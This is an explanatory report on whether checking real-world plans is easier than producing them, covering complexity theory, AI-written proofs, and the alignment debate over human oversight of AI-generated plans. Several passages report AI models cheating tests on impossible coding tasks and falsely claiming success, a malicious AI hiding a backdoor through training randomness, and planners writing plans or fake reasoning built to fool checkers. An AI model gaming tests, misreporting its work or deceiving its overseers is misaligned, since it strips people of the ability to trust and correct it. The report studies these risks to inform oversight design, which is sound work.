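# Checking real-world plans: whether verifying stays easier than generating when consequences are open-ended

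## What it means to check a plan, and why checking is thought to be easier

A plan is a set of actions proposed to reach a goal, and some of those actions may depend on what happens along the way. The person or AI system that produces the plan is the planner. Before anyone carries it out, a checker usually has to approve it. The checker may be an official, a committee or another AI system. Checkers often could not have written the plans they approve. For example, a city councillor who has to vote on a new source of drinking water has probably never sized a pumping station or modelled the chemistry of a pipe.

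Under some proposals, AI systems would write plans and people would approve them. This arrangement makes sense if checking a piece of work takes much less effort than producing it, a difference called the verification-generation gap. The gap is obvious for a crossword but far less obvious for a plan whose success depends on what it will cause in an uncertain world. AI researchers dispute whether the gap exists for such plans.

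### Certificates, P and NP

The most exact account of the gap between finding an answer and checking one comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, someone might have six weights of 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 59 kilograms and need to know whether some of them add up to exactly 116. Each weight is either in or out, so without a clever method they may have to try all 2⁶ = 64 selections. Checking the answer "31, 38 and 47" takes two additions and one comparison. That answer is a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly.

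With 60 weights, the number of possible selections rises to about a billion billion, but checking one takes at most 59 additions and a comparison. The best algorithms for this problem, which computer scientists call Subset Sum, need far fewer steps than trying every selection. They take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ numbers, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity. For 60 weights that is about a billion steps, and the number doubles with every two weights added.

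The certificate can only prove a "yes". If the target were 100 kilograms instead, the answer would be no, because none of the 64 selections adds up to 100. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of such a "no", so a checker who wants to be sure may have to repeat the search. Similarly, a planner can show that a route reaches the goal by handing over the route, but may have no comparably short proof that no better route exists.

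P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant $k$. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, defines the classes this way and gives factoring large numbers as an example. Online encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors, but multiplying them together to check the answer is easy. Every problem in P is also in NP. As of December 3, 2026, it was still an open question whether the two classes are equal, which would mean that every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution.

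Most complexity theorists expect that P is not equal to NP. A proof would show that no algorithm can solve every case of certain NP problems, including Subset Sum, in polynomial time. Fortnow pointed out in another post on Computational Complexity (2026) that such a proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

Such a proof would not imply that the gap is exponential. Many theorists had assumed an exponential gap for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The running time grows more slowly than exponential, though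 still far faster than polynomial.

A proof would also reveal little about problems of the size people meet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its best algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers any input that fits in a computer's memory. The theorem is about what happens as problems grow without limit. Similarly, a proof that P equals NP would not by itself make finding a solution as fast as checking one, since a check might take $n^2$ steps and a search $n^{50}$.

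The most important limit for plans is that NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Proving that P is not equal to NP would show that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, but it would give no reason to think that a proposed water supply can be checked quickly.

### A proof nobody had read

The gap between finding an answer and checking it is widest in formal mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP conjecture. The theorem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For the three-by-three table holding the numbers 1 to 9, Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means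 (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

The sums look almost alike, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a polynomial number of operations. According to the new theorem, no such shortcut exists for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the lower bounds on the number of operations for an $n \times n$ table as $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ in Anthropic's paper and $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$ in OpenAI's. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations.

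The result does not settle P versus NP. Circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computers, which can manipulate individual bits, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96% after the news.

Nobody knows a short certificate that would make the value of a large permanent easy to check. The gap between finding and checking appears instead in the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, since finding one took 47 years. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. OpenAI's proof runs to about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). Lean had accepted Anthropic's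 proof before any mathematician had worked through it, and Aaronson considers this kind of certification well beyond what journals normally demand.

People still have to read the statement the machine has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean spots this at once.

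Other statements take longer. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. The blogger could compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking still takes a tiny amount of effort compared with finding the proof, and the checker doesn't need to be as good a mathematician as the prover.

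### What makes a task easy to check

Lean works because everything that bears on the answer is in the file. The AI researcher Jason Wei drew up a more general list of conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), an essay on why AI systems learn some tasks sooner than others. Wei argues that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how far the task has these properties:

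1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei acknowledges that checking is sometimes no easier than generating. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes one sentence to propose ("Eat only bison and broccoli") and years to test on a population. Wei also explains that doing some of the work beforehand can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare a programmer much tedious reading of code.

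Such preparation helps when many people attempt the same problem, or when someone already knows the answer. A plan for one city's water has no answer key. It also does poorly on most of Wei's other conditions. Residents may disagree about what a good outcome is, the result takes years to arrive, the city can try only one source at a time, and a wet decade can make a bad plan look good. The city can rank plans by cost or days of shortage, but only after the fact or in a simulation.

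Wei's list is about training, where a system makes thousands of attempts. Someone who has to approve a single plan has slightly different needs, and four questions help show how much such a plan differs from a sudoku.

| What the checker receives | Are the rules fixed? | Is everything the checker needs on the page? | Can one run and rerun it cheaply? | Can one undo a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
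| A completed sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes, by going over the grid again | Yes, with an eraser |
| A formal proof | Yes, the rules of the logic | Yes, once the definitions are included | Usually, though very long proofs need a large computer | Yes, by withdrawing the claim |
| A program | Mostly; the language is fixed, but users and connected systems change | Partly; its behaviour in use depends on data and other software | Usually, on a test machine | Often, by restoring the old version, but not if it has leaked private data |
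| A plan to change a city's water supply | No; demand, prices, laws and weather all change | No; much depends on buried pipes and on what residents do | No, except in a model or on a small scale | Only in part; the city can switch back, but illness and corroded pipes remain |

How hard a program is to check depends on what it does. A sorting routine is nearly as easy to check as a sudoku, but software that controls the valves of a waterworks is hard to check for most of the same reasons as the water plan.

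### Four claims in one

"This plan will work" is really several claims, and each calls for a different kind of check. Suppose a city proposes to stop buying water from a distant reservoir and to draw it from a nearby river. Whoever approves the plan accepts all of the following:

- The city can carry out the steps. It can get the permits, hire the contractors and build the treatment plant before the old contract ends.
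- The world model predicts success. A world model is whatever a planner or checker uses to predict what follows from an action, whether a hydraulic simulation or an engineer's unspoken experience. Given its assumptions about rainfall, demand and pipes, enough clean water reaches the taps.
- The world model is right. The river really does carry that much water in a dry August, and the treated water really does leave the old pipes intact.
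- The specification captures what people want. A specification is a precise statement of what counts as success or failure, such as so many litres a day at such a pressure and price.

Any of these can be true while another is false. A flawless simulation is worthless if it models the wrong river, and a correct forecast of cheap, plentiful water does not help if the specification omitted lead. From here on, this report focuses on feasible steps, successful prediction and an accurate world model. Whether people have asked for the right thing is a large, separate subject, as much about values as about plans, and the report discusses it only where a specification leaves something out.

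These claims can be hard to check because checking requires too much computation, or because information or a specification is missing. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

P and NP describe the difficulty of needing too much computation. The checker has the plan and a world model and could in principle work out the answer, but there are too many cases. Twenty events that may or may not happen give more than a million possible futures. A faster computer, a better algorithm or a good certificate can help.

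None of these helps a checker who lacks information. If nobody recorded which streets have lead pipes, no calculation on the plan will locate them, so someone has to dig to find them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish gaps between checking and generating that are due to computation from those due to factual knowledge, where recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. They trained language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. So a checker can get by with less information than a planner, at least for simple facts like these.

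But a checker still needs some training data on the facts it checks. When Davidson and colleagues tested leading commercial models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, the models could neither produce nor recognise facts that too few sources had recorded. When a fact changed and the experimental models were trained on the new answer, they stopped producing the old one but still accepted both as correct, so a checker with this problem would approve a plan based on outdated facts.

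Without a specification, a checker can measure many things but can't be sure they are the right ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied short stories, which have no answer key. The models could often pick out the better of their own drafts, so checking was still somewhat easier than writing, although another AI model judged which draft was better. When a fixed checklist of criteria became the target of training, the model learned what the checklist rewarded. Its scores rose almost to the maximum, but its stories were not consistently better than the untrained model's.

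To remedy this, Motwani and colleagues compared drafts in pairs and added a new criterion every hundred training steps, before the model had exhausted the old ones. Human readers then preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. A story-writing model can go through more than a thousand training steps, and each one is another chance to notice what the checklist left out. But a council that approves a new water source has to settle most of its criteria before the vote, and may not think of lead until the river water has run through the old pipes for a year.

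## The arguments for and against applying the rule to plans

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes a way to have AI systems plan large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. People set a goal and a budget, and AI systems generate many different plans. Other AI systems criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one with their help. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps while others monitor the results. No system both makes the plan and acts on it, so a system with bad aims has fewer chances to pursue them unseen.

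The result then depends on which plan is chosen. If neither the critics nor the people can tell a good factory plan from a bad one, asking for fifty plans instead of one mostly raises the odds that a bad plan will look excellent.

Much of the debate over whether people can make such choices has been about AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A proposal for making a powerful AI safe is a plan whose consequences nobody has seen yet, so most of the arguments also apply to plans for factories and water supplies.

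### What people already check cheaply

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), who then worked at OpenAI, called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and gave examples from unrelated fields. Formal problems in NP follow the rule, assuming that P is not equal to NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can tell which of two phones is nicer to hold, though they could not build either. Companies spend far less effort judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If those judgements were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and firms that didn't evaluate employees would do better.

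Leike's figures come from peer review. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviewers then spend about three hours each on it, or 12 hours in all. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and they agree on acceptance 94% of the time for papers rated highly enough to earn a talk or a spotlight.

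Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claims only that reviewers can recognise a paper that belongs at NeurIPS, whether or not such papers advance human knowledge.

Leike also mentions food supplements, which buyers judge badly. Nobody can measure a supplement's active ingredient without expensive laboratory equipment, so shops sell many supplements that don't contain what the label lists. A councillor reading a water plan is often in a position more like the supplement buyer's than the phone buyer's.

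### Checking without trying

Leike lists several exceptions to the rule. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is much easier than telling whether scrambled data hide one. Work designed to fool the checker can also be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know the trick would find nothing wrong in the training code.

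Leike's most important reservation for plans is that it remains an open question how much easier evaluation is than generation when the checker gets no feedback from the real world. Leike gives the example of code that nobody dares to run because it may contain an attack. Rewriting that code from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Most of the everyday examples do rely on feedback. The shopper has held the phone, and the manager has seen a year's work. Even the NeurIPS reviewer usually reads experimental results. A councillor who votes on a new river intake has no such feedback, because the plan has no results yet.

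Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that with a sufficiently capable AI this makes the check hopeless. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to item 29, an AGI's outputs take effect through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly understand, so they "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". In item 30, Yudkowsky adds that an AI can do what people can't because it knows things about the world that they don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out what its plan will do. If they can follow every effect of the plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that field.

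Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. Even with the correct design, people of that time could not have worked out why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they didn't know. The example is convincing as a case where a design is hard to judge on paper. It is much less convincing as a case where a design is hard to judge by trying it, since they could have switched the machine on, and this leads back to Leike's open question.

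Item 30 also sets a very high standard, since nobody understands all the effects of a city's water plan, even one written by people. Councils approve such plans anyway, partly because they have reason to think the planners are honest. Yudkowsky says they would have no such reason with an AI, and points out that a checker couldn't vouch for the plans of an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. So whether a plan can be approved without being fully understood depends a lot on whether the planner is trying to deceive.

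Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejected the conclusion in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because, he argued, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. But in research and development, people can build prototypes and watch them fail. Christiano accepts in the same post that people usually solve technical problems this way, and that for some of the highest-level questions about AI they will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead. The record of ordinary engineering is therefore weaker evidence about those questions.

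### A program that stops

John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, offered a task that reverses the rule. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. Checking whether any given program halts is harder. The checker can run it and wait, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later or might run forever.

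No cleverer method works for every program either. Suppose a checker could always correctly report whether a program halts. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker reports that it halts and stopping if the checker reports that it runs forever. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker exists. Verifying can therefore be impossible in general even when generating is trivial.

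Christiano replied that a pile of sand would make the same point. Anyone can produce a pile more than six inches tall by making one of twelve inches, while judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. But a customer who received that pile would ask for a taller one rather than buy the instruments. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic can ask for a clearer one. A council can do the same with a water plan it can't follow. Drexler also considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection.

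Christiano also argued that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm. Finding out whether a large program has a security hole may take a very long search, because an attacker can hide the hole in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. Once someone points to the hole, confirming it usually takes little work. So one AI system could search for flaws in another's work, and people would only have to confirm what it found.

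Wentworth answered that the difficulty lies in claims about all possible inputs. A program is secure only if no input can break it. A hostile planner will look for a plan that fools the checker, and no checker sends back a plan that seems perfectly clear. On this view, peer review looks easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that under such a penalty nobody would be competent to write one either, and that people can delegate work to AI as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That seems right for work done in many small pieces, where a cheat who is caught a third of the time will not last long. It is less reassuring for a plan that a city approves only once, such as one for its water supply.

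They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Wentworth thought that if some flaws were nearly impossible to confirm, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples shows little. Christiano answered that one can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, someone who reports a flaw and isn't believed can prove it by attacking the system.

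Wentworth makes a related argument that doesn't require a hostile planner. Most of the possible ten-page proposals that look good to a reader are not good, because being good is a further demanding condition. Someone who picks proposals by how good they look will therefore mostly pick bad ones. Christiano objected that this would apply equally to proposals by human authors, however clever their readers, which suggested to him that the counting argument leaves out something important. According to Wentworth, the cases differ because human authors know how they arrived at a proposal and can show their reasoning. An AI's real reasoning may be so unlike a person's that producing a readable fake is easier for it than explaining how it really reached the proposal.

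The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy corrected the halting example on formal grounds. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, and for each question anyone can choose what counts as a proof. For any question about an input $x$, suppose an algorithm $A$ finds a proof in format $V$ whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. We can then define a new format $V'$ in which every proof is a blank page, and the checker runs $A$ on $x$ and accepts if $A$ finds a proof. Checking in $V'$ takes no more work than generating in $V$, so with a free choice of format, checking is never harder than generating. Wentworth's example shows only that checking can be harder in one fixed format, in this case a bare program with no explanation.

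Kosoy is right, but the result is little help to a councillor. The checker in $V'$ ignores the planner and repeats the entire search, so the checker must be someone who could have written the plan.

### Choosing a refrigerator

Kosoy's argument covers only questions that someone has stated exactly. The discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) includes an everyday question that nobody has stated exactly, which is what refrigerator is best according to a shopper's own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of that refrigerator and false of all the others. Even a perfect simulation of the shopper would not be enough, because neither what people say they want nor what they buy is the same as their long-term values. A formal proof wouldn't help either, because the shopper could not tell whether its assumptions about them were right.

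The refrigerator example was meant to show that most real problems lie outside NP. One reply was that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all. Complexity theorists do study problems whose answers are probably hard to check, such as counting how many assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. But that problem can be solved by trying every assignment, even if doing so takes impractically long. Nobody can describe any method for choosing the refrigerator, however slow, because the shopper has no specification of what counts as the best one. If someone could write down a quick way to score each refrigerator, the problem would become easy, because the shopper could score them all and buy the best.

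In another example, the problem is instead a lack of information. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and a fault in any part ruins the whole. The launch fails, and even afterwards the worker who made the backup connector can't tell whether that part was to blame. Leike's argument from jobs doesn't work in such a company, because the managers can't judge anyone by results.

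In the 2024 post, Wentworth expects that anyone who studied a random object at home, such as a keyboard or a chair, would usually find a fault that was well worth paying to remove. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Commenters objected that this is an argument against "verification is easy", whereas the rule is only that verification is easier than generation. A chair can give its owner a sore neck for years and still be much easier to judge than to build. Wentworth replied that with AI, a single hard-to-verify property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it. This view is more useful to someone approving a plan, because checking the water plan may take a hundredth of the work of writing it and still miss the lead.

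### The air conditioner test

In 2022 Wentworth and Christiano tested part of their disagreement on a portable air conditioner. Wentworth had chosen a top-rated model as an example of a product with a serious fault that buyers overlook. Its single hose blows hot air from the room out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. A second hose would prevent this and add at most $20 to a machine that costs $300 to $500. Christiano thought the single hose reduced the machine's efficiency by only 25–30%.

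Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) set out the method before the test and explained that alignment researchers would care about the result because, if most people overlook serious problems, they may also overlook fatal ones in AI. Wentworth had chosen the example to suit that view, so a correct prediction would be only weak evidence for it, but a wrong one would count against it. The plan was to run a single-hose air conditioner in a bedroom with and without a second, cardboard hose, wait for the temperature to settle, and compare how much cooler the room was than the air outside. Wentworth was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least half.

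| | Increase in the temperature difference with a second hose |
|---|---|
| Wentworth's prediction | At least 50%, most likely about 100% |
| Christiano's prediction | 33–43% |
| Measured, low fan | 10% |
| Measured, high fan | 19% |
| Wentworth's later reanalysis, high fan | About 100% |

Both predictions were wrong. Wentworth (2022), in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, concluded that the measure was poor. Even with the machine off, the room stayed 13.1°F (7.3°C) cooler than the air outside, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Relative to that baseline, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis chosen after the results were in. The comparison was also rough, because it was 82°F outside with the machine off and 85–88°F for most of the testing.

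Christiano didn't think the results meaningfully changed the estimate, and moved it to 35–40% only after working through the effect of humidity. Christiano had made two mistakes that happened to cancel out, and a commenter had pointed out one of them. This fits Christiano's view that people can recognise a consideration they failed to think of. But Christiano also expected to be wrong about AI in many similar ways, even in cases that look simple.

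Another commenter found that only three of the 694 air conditioners on a large Dutch shopping site had two hoses, and took this as strong evidence that manufacturers give buyers what they need in a country with few hot days. Someone who shares Wentworth's view could take the same figure as evidence that hardly any buyers notice the fault. One appliance in one bedroom can't show how often people overlook serious problems. But this was a physical question that anyone could test in a day, and the two sides still disagreed afterwards about the size of the effect and whether buyers were making a mistake.

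### When there are no clear criteria

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues against relying on human checks, even if the AI doesn't sabotage the work. It considers a programme in which AI systems do most of the research into whether the next AI system is safe. Some of this work consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". People can judge some things reliably without clear criteria, such as whether a picture shows a bus. Human checks become a problem when the criteria are unclear and people's judgement is also wrong in a consistent direction.

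Science has often recovered from such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. But people who wrongly judge a powerful AI to be safe may not get the chance to correct their mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some errors will be unlike any a person would make, as when an AI testing another AI for deception names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test. The evidence so far is mixed. On impossible coding tasks, one model from the first half of 2026 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and another falsely reported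 success in 29% of samples. But many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

A safety assessment can go wrong even if every study in it is sound, because someone may combine the studies incorrectly. Suppose ten studies all find that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A city could make the same mistake by treating ten reports on a river as independent when they all used the same rainfall record.

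In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith shares many of these worries but is more hopeful. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or look into the authors' reputation and the peer review. Most people do some of both. A manager who can catch honest mistakes in code, but not deliberate sabotage, can still rely on an employee who has no wish to sabotage it.

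This distinction also helps in assessing Leike's argument that if people can't evaluate alignment research, even a human who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else of it. Colleagues usually have good reason to believe that a human author was trying to do good work, but Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they use experiments and mathematics, and their record is good. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. A water plan has parts of each kind. A laboratory can test how river water affects old pipes, but planners can only reason about what residents will do in twenty years.

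Carlsmith hopes to have AI do the experimental research first, because people can evaluate it fairly well, and to use the results to improve how people evaluate everything else. For instance, researchers could train an AI only on data up to a certain date and score its forecasts against what happened next. They could also hide mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether readers who missed them at first can find them with an AI's help. The plan only needs AI systems that match the best human experts. Even so, Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could judge new research in string theory, however much AI systems debated it for them.

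Several premises in this dispute depend on empirical questions, such as how often people catch a serious flaw in a plan and how much they would improve with more time and expertise. Others are whether a layperson can confirm a real flaw that a critic points out without also accepting false alarms, whether AI planners make mistakes that are harder to spot than human ones, and whether skills learned on tasks with known answers carry over to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such questions with tasks that experts can judge and laypeople can't, and with finished research that an AI has not yet seen. The halting result and Kosoy's construction are theorems, so no experiment will change them, and only the shopper can say what would make a refrigerator the best one. Yudkowsky's premise is also empirical but may be the hardest to test, because it concerns planners who know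 more than any expert who could check their work.

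## Calculating a plan's chance of success when the world model is given

Suppose the planner and the checker agree on a world model, meaning they accept the same list of relevant facts, the same possible actions and the same probabilities for what each action does. The planner's honesty then matters much less, because the checker can in principle recalculate everything. However, the recalculation may require more computation than the checker can do.

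The checker's task, plan evaluation, is to calculate how likely a given plan is to reach its goal. The planner's task, plan existence, is to decide whether any plan of a given size reaches the goal with more than a given probability. A planner who can answer this yes-or-no question can also construct such a plan by asking it repeatedly and fixing a little more of the plan each time.

### Building a sand castle

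Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, illustrate both tasks with a day at the beach. Only two facts matter, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. At the start there is neither, and the goal is a castle. The builder has two actions:

- Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. If there is already a moat, digging changes nothing.
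- Erecting produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, because a moat keeps the waves off. When an attempt behind a moat fails, the moat also collapses half the time. Once built, a castle stays up.

Evaluating the plan "dig, dig, erect" takes one line. Both digs fail with probability 1/4, so the builder has a moat with probability 3/4, and the chance of a castle is

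$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}=0.4375.$$

A planner looking for the best three-step plan has to do a similar calculation for all eight.

| Plan | Chance of a castle |
|---|---|
| Erect, erect, erect | 0.578 |
| Dig, erect, erect | 0.563 |
| Erect, dig, erect | 0.531 |
| Dig, dig, erect | 0.438 |
| Erect, erect, dig | 0.438 |
| Dig, erect, dig | 0.375 |
| Erect, dig, dig | 0.250 |
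| Dig, dig, dig | 0 |

The best plan ignores the moat. Three unprotected attempts all fail with probability $(3/4)^3$, which leaves a 57.8% chance of success.

The checker's work depends on what the planner claims. The checker needs one calculation to confirm that the plan "dig, dig, erect" works 43.75% of the time. It needs eight, as many as the planner needed, to confirm that no three-step plan works more than 57.8% of the time. The same check for 20-step plans would take more than a million calculations.

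In this example, some algebra makes that work unnecessary. With $n$ steps, erecting every time fails with probability $(3/4)^n$. Digging once and then erecting fails with probability $(3/4)^n+(1/4)^n$, which is always slightly higher. An induction on $n$ extends this to every plan, including plans that look at the beach before each step. So a checker can confirm in a few minutes that the best 20-step plan never digs. But the argument works because the beach's rules are so simple, and nobody knows how to find a similar one for every world model.

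The builder could also use a conditional plan that digs up to three times, stops digging as soon as there is a moat, and then makes one attempt at the castle. This plan succeeds with probability 0.469 and needs 1.75 digs on average, so it is more likely to succeed than "dig, dig, erect", with fewer digs on average. A looping plan that keeps trying until the castle stands will eventually succeed with probability 1.

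### How hard evaluation becomes

The beach has only four states, but a model with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million, and a complete table of what a single action does would need about a million rows and a million columns. Modellers therefore write compact descriptions, which give each fact's new value in terms of a few other facts, as the rules for the sand castle do. Complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the description, so going through all the states counts as fast if the description lists every state, but exponential if the description is compact.

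To state how hard the two tasks are, Littman and colleagues use three classes of problem beyond P and NP:

- PP, for probabilistic polynomial time, contains questions about majorities. A typical one gives a logical formula and asks whether more than half of all the ways of assigning true and false to its variables satisfy it. Each assignment is quick to check, but there are $2^n$ of them for $n$ variables, and nobody knows a short certificate for "more than half".
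- $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ contains problems that a computer could solve by guessing a short answer and then settling a PP question about it. A typical one asks whether someone can fix some of a formula's variables so that more than half of the assignments to the rest satisfy it.
- PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some board games, extended to larger boards, are in this class.

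Each class contains the one before it, and PP contains NP. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. All these classes might turn out to equal P, though complexity theorists don't expect it.

Every entry in the following table means "complete for this class".

| Kind of plan | Evaluating it, compact model | Finding one, compact model | Evaluating it, explicit model | Finding one, explicit model |
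|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | PP | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ | PL | NP |
| Conditional, no loops | PP | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ | PL | NP |
| With loops | PSPACE | PSPACE | PL | NP |
| Order partly open, judged by its best order | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ | NP | NP |
| Order partly open, judged by the average | PP | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ | PP | NP |
| Order partly open, judged by its worst order | $\mathrm{co\text{-}NP^{PP}}$ | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ | co-NP | NP |

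PL is a class of easy problems inside P. Co-NP is NP with "yes" and "no" swapped, so a "no" has a short certificate and a "yes" may not. The same swap turns $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$ into $\mathrm{co\text{-}NP^{PP}}$.

In an explicit model, evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is easy and finding one is hard. In a compact model, finding a plan is still harder than evaluating it, assuming the complexity classes differ, but evaluating it is hard too. A one-step plan is enough to prove this. For any logical formula, we can define a world with a single action that sets each variable by tossing a coin and reaches the goal if the formula comes out true. Taking that action once succeeds more than half the time exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. A fast method for evaluating every such plan would therefore quickly solve every problem in PP, which contains NP and therefore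 Subset Sum.

In the puzzle with the six weights, the answer "31, 38 and 47" was its own certificate, but a checker who receives a plan with uncertain effects still has to count the futures in which it works to find its chance of success. This counting is hard in the same way as computing the permanent, a standard example of a complete counting problem.

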